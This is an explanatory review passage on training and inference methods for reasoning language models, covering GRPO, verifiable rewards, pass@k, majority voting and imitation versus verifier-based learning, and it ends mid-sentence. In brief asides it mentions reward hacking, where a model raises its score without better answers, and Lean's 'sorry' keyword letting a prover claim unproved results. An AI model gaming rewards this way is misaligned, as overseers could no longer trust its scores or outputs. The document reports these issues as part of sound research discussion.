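# Can Inference-Time Computation Replace Verifiers and Supervised Reward? Reasoning Methods and the System 2 Debate

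## What is being asked, and the terms needed

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 made the idea popular in late 2024, and *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes such models as a standard part of new releases. Training them usually requires problems whose answers a program can check, so it relies heavily on mathematics and programming. A growing body of research tries to reduce that dependence. Some of it has the model compute for longer when it answers. Some relies on pretraining alone, the stage in which a model learns from unlabelled text, images or video.

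*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method behind a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, the model wrote an average of 8,793 tokens (words or pieces of words) of working per problem and solved 61.8% of them. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Its mathematical training set contained about 26,000 problems, each with a reference answer. A program gave the model's final answer a score of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the steps leading to it were sound.

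DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to these automatic rewards. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during that training. So the pretrained model could already solve about one problem in six without the answer keys, and the dispute is over how much of the improvement required them.

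AIME suits this kind of training unusually well because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. As a test, it has little room left to measure improvement. In *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 problems from the 2026 contest, with one attempt at each.

Two good legal briefs on the same case may share hardly a sentence, and one brief can get the statute right and the facts wrong. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that open-ended work in general can succeed in some respects and fail in others, so no single fixed test settles whether it is good. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for translating law into a formal language that software can verify, but the test cases come from legal commentary and worked examples, so the method still depends on experts. Video has no answer key either. A model can learn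 from video by predicting the next frame, but that is far from showing that it would make good use of extra time to think about what it sees.

Even in mathematics, some problems have no answer key. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine. Later systems have used models to judge proofs instead. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models found all six of its submitted proofs for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad within about 707 million generated tokens. It also reports a grading error that appears to come from a blind spot shared by model-based verifiers. Systems can evidently get good results without an answer key, but they still need a verifier, which can make mistakes.

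### Prediction, base models and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. During pretraining, an algorithm goes through an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that models learn a great deal about language from this training alone. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or rewarded for being right.

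Researchers call this training unsupervised because it needs no human labels or rewards, but it still involves human guidance. DeepSeek's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, including a substantial amount of mathematics and code, and the company acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. When a base model reasons well, it may have learned some of that ability from the people and models that wrote the worked solutions in its training text.

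Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. For a test text of N tokens to which the model gives probability P, perplexity is P^(−1/N), and lower is better. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a language of three words, *red*, *green* and *blue*, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3, because it treats the three words as equally likely each time. A model that gives *red* 0.8 and the others 0.1 each assigns the text a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04096, so its perplexity is 1.89.

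Several proposals for learning to think without rewards report their gains in perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. Lower perplexity is encouraging, but Jurafsky and Martin warn that it does not guarantee better performance on a real task. They also warn that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if both use the same vocabulary.

### Rewards and verifiers

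In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to supply correct outputs for the model to imitate, but the model has to happen to produce good ones before the reward can reinforce them.

A verifier is anything that scores a proposed answer, such as an answer key, a suite of software tests, a program that checks formal proofs, or another trained model. Training on DeepSeek's 26,000 problems is an example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer, and a rollout is one complete attempt, including both the chain of thought and the answer.

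A trained model can serve as the verifier where no automatic check exists, though somewhat less reliably. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek used a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses a judge would prefer. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its score without giving better answers. A wrong final answer is much harder to get past an answer key than past a reward model.

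Verifiers have two uses, and much of the confusion in this field comes from mixing them up. Training can use a verifier's scores to update the model. At inference time, a verifier can pick the best of several candidate answers without changing the model.

### Pass@k

To see how much a good verifier could add at the time of answering, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

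pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. For a benchmark, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) computes the chance of at least one success in k attempts for each problem, then averages across problems. In practice the chance per attempt is unknown, so the chance over k attempts has to be estimated. The standard method, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces to the paper on OpenAI's Codex, is to draw n ≥ k samples, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

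Using a model's average accuracy as p in the formula overestimates the benefit of extra attempts, because problems differ in difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 with one attempt. If it had that same chance of solving every problem, 64 attempts would almost guarantee a perfect score. The measured pass@64 was 90.0%. The model finds some problems easy and others nearly impossible, so most extra attempts go to problems it would solve anyway or would never solve. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves more generally that the textbook curve is an upper bound when samples are correlated, and that if the model never solves some fraction of the problems, no amount of sampling can raise its score above the remaining fraction.

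Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the k samples. Benchmarks have an answer key for this, but a user with a new problem needs another way to choose. One of the simplest is majority voting, which keeps the most frequent final answer. Majority voting over 64 samples raised DeepSeek-R1's score on AIME 2024 to 86.7%, well above its single-attempt score but below the 90.0% that perfect selection would have reached.

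### Where the extra computation goes

Majority voting uses computation to draw more samples, each independent of the rest, which is parallel scaling. A model can instead write a longer chain of thought, in which later steps build on earlier ones. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls this sequential scaling and describes a blunt way to force it, which is to block the marker that ends the model's thinking and append the word "Wait" so that the model keeps thinking.

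A model can also take more internal steps for each prediction without writing more text. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) points out that a standard transformer therefore cannot use more layers for a difficult token than for an obvious one. Other designs can reuse their layers, or revise a tentative prediction several times before producing the final one. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) describes this kind of computation in the model's internal state as underexplored compared with methods that work through written language. It is attractive for video, where the model is not predicting text.

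These ways of using computation are not interchangeable. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that majority voting over 64 samples raised the AIME 2024 score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write long chains of thought, only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Comparing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1 does not isolate the effect of long chains, because DeepSeek-R1 was trained with verifiable rewards to use them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) provides a cleaner test. On tasks that require many steps in a row, it compares Google's Gemma 3 model using a chain of thought with the same model using a majority vote over enough short answers to match the number of tokens. Voting helped a little, but far less than the chain of thought. The same paper notes that voting is highly competitive in areas such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, so the ranking depends on the task.

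*Interaction Scaling* (2026) observes that more samples and longer chains draw only on the model's weights and the prompt, whereas running a program or searching an index brings in outside information. Extra internal steps also draw only on the weights and the prompt. Such computation can still be useful. A proof contains only what was already implicit in the axioms, yet finding one can take years. But if neither the weights nor the prompt settles which of two answers is right, thinking for longer will not settle it either. Any replacement for a verifier needs a source of information, and it is worth identifying that source for each proposal.

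### System 1 and System 2

AI researchers often describe this in terms borrowed from psychology. In the popular version, System 1 is fast, intuitive and automatic, while System 2 is slow and deliberate. Stanovich introduced the labels in 1999 as neutral names for two sets of properties that many rival theories shared.

Psychologists who work on the distinction define it more narrowly. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) define reflective thinking as thinking that needs working memory, the limited store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, and involves "cognitive decoupling", which lets a person reason about a hypothetical situation. Intuitive processes run autonomously and need no working memory. Evans and Stanovich treat speed as only a typical correlate, so they reject the assumption that fast thinking must be intuitive. They also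 reject the assumption that reflective thinking always gets the right answer. They gave up the terms System 1 and System 2 because these suggest exactly two systems in the brain, and now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes.

Gladstone and colleagues use "System 2 thinking" in the popular sense, and in their experiments it means improving a prediction through extra computation. They name three features of human deliberation that a model should match: spending more effort on harder problems, representing uncertainty, and checking predictions. They acknowledge that the list is incomplete. Whether a model with these features deserves the psychological label is disputed, but researchers can measure how much the extra computation improves predictions without settling that.

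### Three questions that often run together

Claims that a model can "reason without a verifier" may be answering any of the following:

- When a model has produced several candidate answers, can extra computation replace the verifier that would choose among them?
- When a model is in training, can extra computation replace the reward?
- Can pretraining alone teach a model to make good use of extra computation?

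A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence for a yes to the others. DeepSeek-R1 needed no answer key to choose answers by majority voting, but this is no evidence that it could have been trained without keys, since it had just learned from 26,000 of them.

Training without an answer key can still depend on outside judgement. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a reward model as the judge, improved mathematical and coding ability nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did. On open-ended tasks, the reward model was necessary, and training with a verifier reached a plateau whichever prompts were used. But a reward model reflects the preferences in its own training data, so the training was still supervised, though less visibly. The experiments also ran with the models' thinking mode off and a fixed generation budget, which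 leaves open whether the models learned to use more computation.

Gladstone and colleagues ask the pretraining question in its most demanding form: "Can we rely entirely on unsupervised learning to develop System 2 Thinking?" They object that existing methods work only for one kind of data, only on problems with checkable answers, or only after further supervised training. They want an ability that carries over to any problem and any kind of data, with no supervision from people, rewards or other models. This rules out both reward models and answer keys, and it allows a verifier only if the model learns to verify from the same raw data it uses to learn to predict.

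## How verifiable rewards train reasoning models

Once the model's answers have been marked right or wrong against an answer key, an algorithm uses the marks to update the model. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train both R1-Zero and R1. GRPO is still in use, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, draws on the version in DeepSeek-V4.

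### One training step

In each step of R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checked every answer and gave it a reward. GRPO then compared answers only with other answers to the same question. For a group with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

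Suppose 2 of the 8 answers in a group are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general form. If a share p of the group is right, right answers get √((1−p)/p) and wrong ones get −√(p/(1−p)). With 6 right answers out of 8, each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. So GRPO gives the most weight per answer to rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones.

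If all 8 answers are wrong, or all 8 are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) This seriously limits training on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an 85% chance of producing no right answer in a group of 16. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) suggests that this scarcity of informative groups may be one reason reinforcement learning uses samples so inefficiently. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding the final answer produced no progress on extremely hard mathematics problems. Rewarding partial progress helped, but it required a reference solution to each problem.

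GRPO has two further parts, both of which restrain the update. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the later batches the model had already changed since it wrote the answers. Let ρ_i be the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. For each answer, GRPO maximises

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β × KL.

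The clip function holds ρ_i between the two limits, which removes the incentive to push one answer's probability very far in a single round. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set a loose upper limit of 11 times the old probability, because a tight limit cut off the learning signal from many tokens. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted from a reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek kept the penalty weak (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps.

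An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good an answer is as it is being written. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this is especially hard with long chains of thought, because the model may later contradict what it has written so far. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second network. However, GRPO gives one advantage to the whole answer, so a bad step in an answer that ends up right is reinforced as much as the good steps.

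### What the training converges towards

The drift penalty makes it possible to write down the ideal result of this kind of training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that if the goal is to maximise expected reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model π₀, the best possible model is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

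where y is a whole answer, r(y) is its reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). A model that starts out right 5% of the time would reach 28% with β = 0.5 and 89% with β = 0.2.

The optimal model reweights the starting model's answers. Correct answers keep the same probabilities relative to each other, and an answer that starts with probability zero stays at zero. Without the penalty, nothing preserves those proportions, and Korbak and colleagues show that the model can collapse onto a few high-reward outputs. Actual training only approximates the formula, and *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises an ongoing dispute over whether training adds abilities or mainly reweights existing ones.

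GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the target somewhat. Mroueh works out the ideal result of repeated rounds without clipping. After each round, the odds of success equal the starting odds multiplied by exp(1/(β√(p(1−p) + c))), where p is the success rate after the previous round and c is a small constant. Under mild assumptions, the success rate settles above its starting value, as long as that value is not zero.

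This mathematics holds whether or not the reward is accurate. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula covers training on human preferences and on verified correctness, and that only the source of r differs. If a faulty check gives a wrong answer a reward of 1, the formula raises that answer's probability as much as it would if the answer were right.

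### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and what followed

When DeepSeek released R1-Zero in early 2025, the usual practice was to have a model imitate worked solutions before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step because it hypothesized that human-written solutions would limit exploration, since they often leave out the reflection and checking that a model could learn from. It prompted the model only to give its reasoning and then an answer. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. DeepSeek used no trained reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit them.

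The training took 10,400 steps and about 101,000 GPU hours, which DeepSeek estimates cost $202,000, not counting pretraining. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME and from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The answers grew longer although nothing in the reward favored length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped. The model had learned to use more inference-time computation because longer reasoning more often led to a right answer. DeepSeek attributes much of the improvement to pretraining, which included enough reasoning text that the base model could already produce plausible solutions for training to reinforce.

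R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and did poorly at general writing. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it to imitate cleaned-up versions of a few thousand correct R1-Zero solutions. This step alone brought AIME accuracy to 59.0%, and a round of reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.0%. Imitation evidently accounted for much of the gain, though the solutions came from a model whose training had required answer keys.

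Later work keeps the principle but puts more effort into checking. *IQuest-Q1* sorts failures by cause before updating the model. The model learns from its own errors, is not penalized for faults in the surrounding software, and does not train on samples where the checker was at fault. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* reports large gains from a reinforcement learning stage that was short relative to pretraining, but does not test whether imitation on the same data would have done as well.

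### Checks that need no human answers

Mroueh distinguishes three kinds of verifiable reward: matching a reference answer, running code, and checking a constraint such as the format of the output. Only the first needs a reference answer, but running code usually requires tests. For some of R1's programming problems, DeepSeek had an earlier model write candidate tests, used existing correct submissions to remove faulty tests, and kept the remaining tests that exposed wrong submissions.

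In a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can confirm every step of a proof without knowing the proof in advance. *AIProver* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral trained its Leanstral model with rewards from Lean. The rewards excluded proofs that used non-standard axioms or "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a gap in a proof. Without those exclusions, a model could earn the reward by assuming what it was supposed to prove. A proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement captures what a mathematician meant by it.

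In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own problems as well. Each problem starts from a program, an input, and the program's output for that input. Given two of these, the model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a program that fits. To create an output-prediction problem, the model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the reference answer.

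The same model proposes problems and solves them. The solver attempts each problem several times, with an average success rate of s. The proposer's reward is 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and 1 − s otherwise. If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, for example, the proposer's reward is 0.875. This steers the proposer away from problems that would give GRPO a group of identical rewards.

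The resulting models beat earlier ones trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples by an average of 1.8 points across mathematics and coding. The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this stage of training, since the base models had already learned from human text and code. The method also still has a verifier, since it uses Python to check every answer. Absolute Zero shows that people do not have to write the problems or the answers, at least where a program can define a correct answer.

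### Whether the skill carries over

The shortage of verifiers would matter much less if training on checkable tasks also improved performance on other tasks. The evidence for transfer between neighbouring fields is encouraging. Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models only on self-made coding tasks, and their average scores in mathematics rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Specialist code models trained with ordinary RLVR gained only 0.65 points there, so transfer seems to depend heavily on the tasks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples, using a separate checker for each theorem. The model's success rate in real analysis rose by 23 percentage points, although that field supplied only 6.7% of the training data.

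Transfer to open-ended work looks much weaker. The successive versions of R1 are useful here because DeepSeek tested each of them on the same benchmarks:

| Benchmark | After first imitation stage | After reasoning rewards | After second imitation stage | Final R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
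| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended answers) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended answers) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Rewards for reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points but barely changed instruction following. On the two open-ended benchmarks, where another model judges the answers, one score rose by about 6 points and the other fell by about 4. The large gains on these two benchmarks came in the last stage, which added rewards from models trained on preferences. I would discount the ArenaHard gain a little, because DeepSeek built its preference data with ArenaHard's prompt format. Even so, the pattern agrees with the plateau that *Where and What to Reward?* found on open-ended tasks.

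### Imitation compared with rewards

R1's history raises the question of whether a verifier is worth using if a model can gain most of its reasoning ability by copying good reasoning. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that under certain conditions it is, and that the verifier's advantage grows with the amount of inference-time computation.

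They compare two ways of improving the same base model, which may use up to H tokens per answer. A "verifier-free" method learns to imitate n correct solutions written by an expert. The expert is the best model within a fixed statistical distance of the base model, which limits how much better it can be. A "verifier-based" method instead receives only n of the base model's own attempts, each with a score based on correctness.

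The scoring rewards speed as well as correctness. An attempt earns nothing until it reaches a correct solution, then 1 point for each token left in the budget. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, an attempt that finds the solution at token 4,000 earns about 6,000 points.

In the worst case, any imitation method falls short of the expert by at least the order of H/√n, while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most the order of H/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. If n equals H, the first shortfall is of order √H and the second stays constant, so the gap grows as √H. For H = n = 10,000, that is roughly 100 points against 1, ignoring constants. But the maximum score grows faster than the gap, so the gap shrinks as a share of the maximum, from about 1% at H = 10,000 to 0.1% at H = 1,000,000. Setlur and colleagues argue that the gap still reflects solving more problems, not just solving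 them faster, because at large budgets the expert can improve only by solving new ones.

The rates differ because an imitator has to learn more than the verifier-based method does. It has to reproduce the whole mixture of expert solutions, some of which go straight to the answer while others backtrack for thousands of tokens. Many slightly different experts could have written the same n solutions, and the resulting uncertainty shrinks only as 1/√n. The verifier-based method has to learn only which attempts score well, and that error shrinks as 1/n. It finds all the scoring rules that fit its labels closely enough, then picks the model whose lowest score under any of those rules is highest.

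The result depends on two properties of the base model. The first is heterogeneity, which means that attempts at the same problem vary widely in how efficiently they reach the answer. This variation makes imitation hard. The second is anti-concentration, which means that the model has a reasonable chance of scoring well above its own average. Suppose half of a model's attempts score 9,000 and half score 1,000. The average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 4,000, so half of all attempts are a full standard deviation above average, and rewards can reinforce them. If instead nine attempts in ten score 5,000 and the tenth scores 0, the scores still vary, but no attempt is far above the average of 4,500.

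Setlur and colleagues tested the theory on a toy problem that required a small language model to produce a hidden sequence of tokens. Reinforcement learning made better use of larger budgets than imitation did. They then moved to MATH with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The imitation method learned from sequences of wrong solutions followed by a right one, while the verifier-based method sampled several answers and let a trained verifier choose the best. The verifier-based method used inference-time computation 8 times more efficiently than the imitation method, and training data 6 times more efficiently. The same selection method beat s1, a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned by imitating the reasoning of Google's Gemini, when the two had equal budgets.

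These experiments support the theorem less directly than they might seem to, because the MATH comparison used best-of-N selection instead of reinforcement learning to save computation. It therefore mainly shows the value of a verifier when answering. The theorem's two conditions do appear to hold in practice. About a quarter of the base model's correct attempts on MATH scored far enough above average, although this condition fails on problems the model never solves. Imitation did better where attempts varied little, both on the toy problem and on MATH.

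*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* later found another weakness of imitation, which fixed the model's formatting but taught it to offer counterexamples even when it should have abstained. The model abstained 0% of the time after imitation and 10% of the time after training with a simple right-or-wrong reward. Developers can also use both methods in turn, as DeepSeek did with R1, and the theorem does not show how much a verifier adds after imitation. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that researchers rarely measure the two contributions separately under controlled conditions. If good demonstrations already come close to solving a task, a verifier can add little, however favourable its rates.

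### What "verifier-free" leaves out

The theorem defines "verifier-free" narrowly, as only imitating an expert's correct solutions. In the toy experiment, the "expert" solutions came from sampling the base model until it produced a correct one, so a verifier had selected the training data before the verifier-free method began.

The theorem neither rules out self-generated rewards nor gives any reason to expect them to work. If the reward comes from a majority vote among the model's own answers, there is no expert to imitate, so the lower bound of H/√n does not apply. There are no correctness labels either, so the upper bound of H/n does not guarantee correct answers. With enough data, the verifier-based method would learn to predict the vote very accurately, but the vote could still be wrong.

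*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) uses a simplified linear model of text generation to study how much the base model limits training with rewards. If the base model gives the right answer with probability α, the number of reward checks needed grows roughly as 1/α. If it does no better than guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Checking each token as the model writes it avoids this exponential growth, but few real tasks have a verifier that detailed.

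Setlur and colleagues left open how rewards for whole answers compare with rewards for individual steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studies this question for learning from a fixed dataset. Scoring only the whole answer generally multiplies the data needed by the number of steps. But when an answer counts as right only if every step is right, the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

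Verifiers are hard to train by imitation. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of a verifier trained to copy an expert's checking. The expert never makes certain mistakes, so its transcripts don't show how to recover from them. Feedback on the verifier's own attempts removes the problem, and in some cases correct reasoning traces collected in advance can supply that feedback.

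Correct demonstrations may therefore contain more information than ordinary imitation extracts. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a result by Joshi and colleagues from the same year that the standard imitation objective can fail to maximise correctness, even though a different algorithm can learn a verifier from the same demonstrations. That algorithm generally takes too much computation to run, so *Entropy Regularization* proposes adding a term to the imitation objective, which takes less, and reports substantially more answers that pass the verifier.

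## Repeated sampling and the problem of choosing an answer

Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one is right, but someone or something still has to pick it out. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the pass@k formula gives a probability of 0.994 that 100 independent samples include a right answer, so a user who can recognise a right answer will almost always get one.

Suppose the user has only a checker that accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, it accepts all 50 right answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. About 34% of the accepted answers (50 of 145) are therefore right, and drawing more samples does not change that proportion.

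Without a checker, the user could take a majority vote, but this can be less accurate than a single sample. If the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, the right answer wins well under 1% of such votes with 100 samples each.

Researchers also call pass@k coverage, and they call the step of picking an answer selection.

### Early results

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced majority voting over chains of thought. They expected different sound lines of reasoning to reach the same answer and faulty ones to reach different answers. They drew 40 samples per question from each of several language models, without further training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% and that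 of the much weaker UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3%. The method requires final answers that can be checked for a match, so it does not directly apply to essays or proofs.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew far more samples, up to 10,000 per problem. On 128 problems from MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also selected answers by majority vote, highest reward-model score, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range of samples, the method that improved most raised accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41%.

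Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct GSM8K answers and found that over 90% were sound, even on problems the model rarely solved. The correct answers were therefore not just lucky guesses, and a better selector would have had soundly reasoned solutions to choose from.

Results were much better where tests could select the answer. SWE-bench Lite consists of real software issues from GitHub. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Repeated sampling could also be cheaper. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. These figures count an issue as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer facing a new bug may not have such tests.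 The tests also gave inconsistent results on the same code for 11.3% of the issues, although leaving those issues out made little difference.

*When More Sampling Hurts* explains why voting accuracy stops improving while coverage rises. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most common answer, so its accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems where that answer is right. On 500 MATH problems with 256 samples each, a small Llama model reached 88% coverage, but its voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples.

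The right answer can win the vote without an outright majority. That Llama model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from problems where the wrong responses were spread over many different answers. In the 5% example, the right answer would win given enough samples if no wrong answer came up more than 2% of the time.

### What voting does for current models

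Newer models get more questions right the first time, which leaves fewer errors for voting to fix. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) recommends reserving voting for difficult problems. The remaining mistakes also tend to recur in every sample. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) drew five samples per question on the American law school admission test. When a frontier model missed a question, it typically chose the same wrong answer all five times, and voting added less than 2 points on the larger of the two test sets. Small models' answers varied far more between samples, and voting added 3.9 to 4.9 points. But voting also made some correct answers wrong. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it corrected 98 answers and spoiled 58.

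Training for reasoning might make wrong answers even more likely to match, but comparing different models can't isolate its effect because they differ in many other ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a chain of thought using the same weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

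However, reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the model was right in fewer than half of its eight samples, from 37% to 14% on average. These effects roughly cancelled out. Across the eight models Althoubi tested, voting on MATH-500 captured about a quarter of the available improvement for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. Weighting the votes by various measures of the model's confidence did not help. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat plain voting after correction for multiple comparisons.

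Voting can also make results worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, and found that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Overall accuracy did not necessarily fall, because gains on the other questions can offset these losses. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) found that voting lowered overall accuracy for Claude Opus 4.5 but raised it for GPT-5.2. It is hard to predict from a model's general ability whether voting will help.

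*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studies methods that overrule the vote after more reasoning or checking. It counts the wrong answers these methods correct separately from the right answers they make wrong, because methods with similar gains in accuracy can make very different numbers of right answers wrong.

The gap between coverage and selection also appears outside mathematics. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) drew 32 samples per question on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. The samples included a correct answer for 87.9% of questions, but voting chose a correct answer for 77.1%.

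With a better selector, coverage can become the main limit. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. One attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and eight attempts included a working solution for 79.0%, which is the coverage. Models that criticised and compared the eight attempts selected a working solution for 76.4%. In 89% of the remaining failures, none of the eight attempts worked. Doubling the attempts to 16 raised coverage only to 79.2%.

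A better model may succeed where more samples do not. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved none of ten problems it had repeatedly missed, even with 100 more samples on each. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the problems on the benchmark's hardest tier in at least one of ten attempts. Digital Applied (2026) reports a score of about 88% for Claude Fable 5 on that tier, though on a later version of the benchmark that corrected many of the problems.

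### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the situation in the 5% example. Let a be the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. If the user picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance of returning a right one after N samples is

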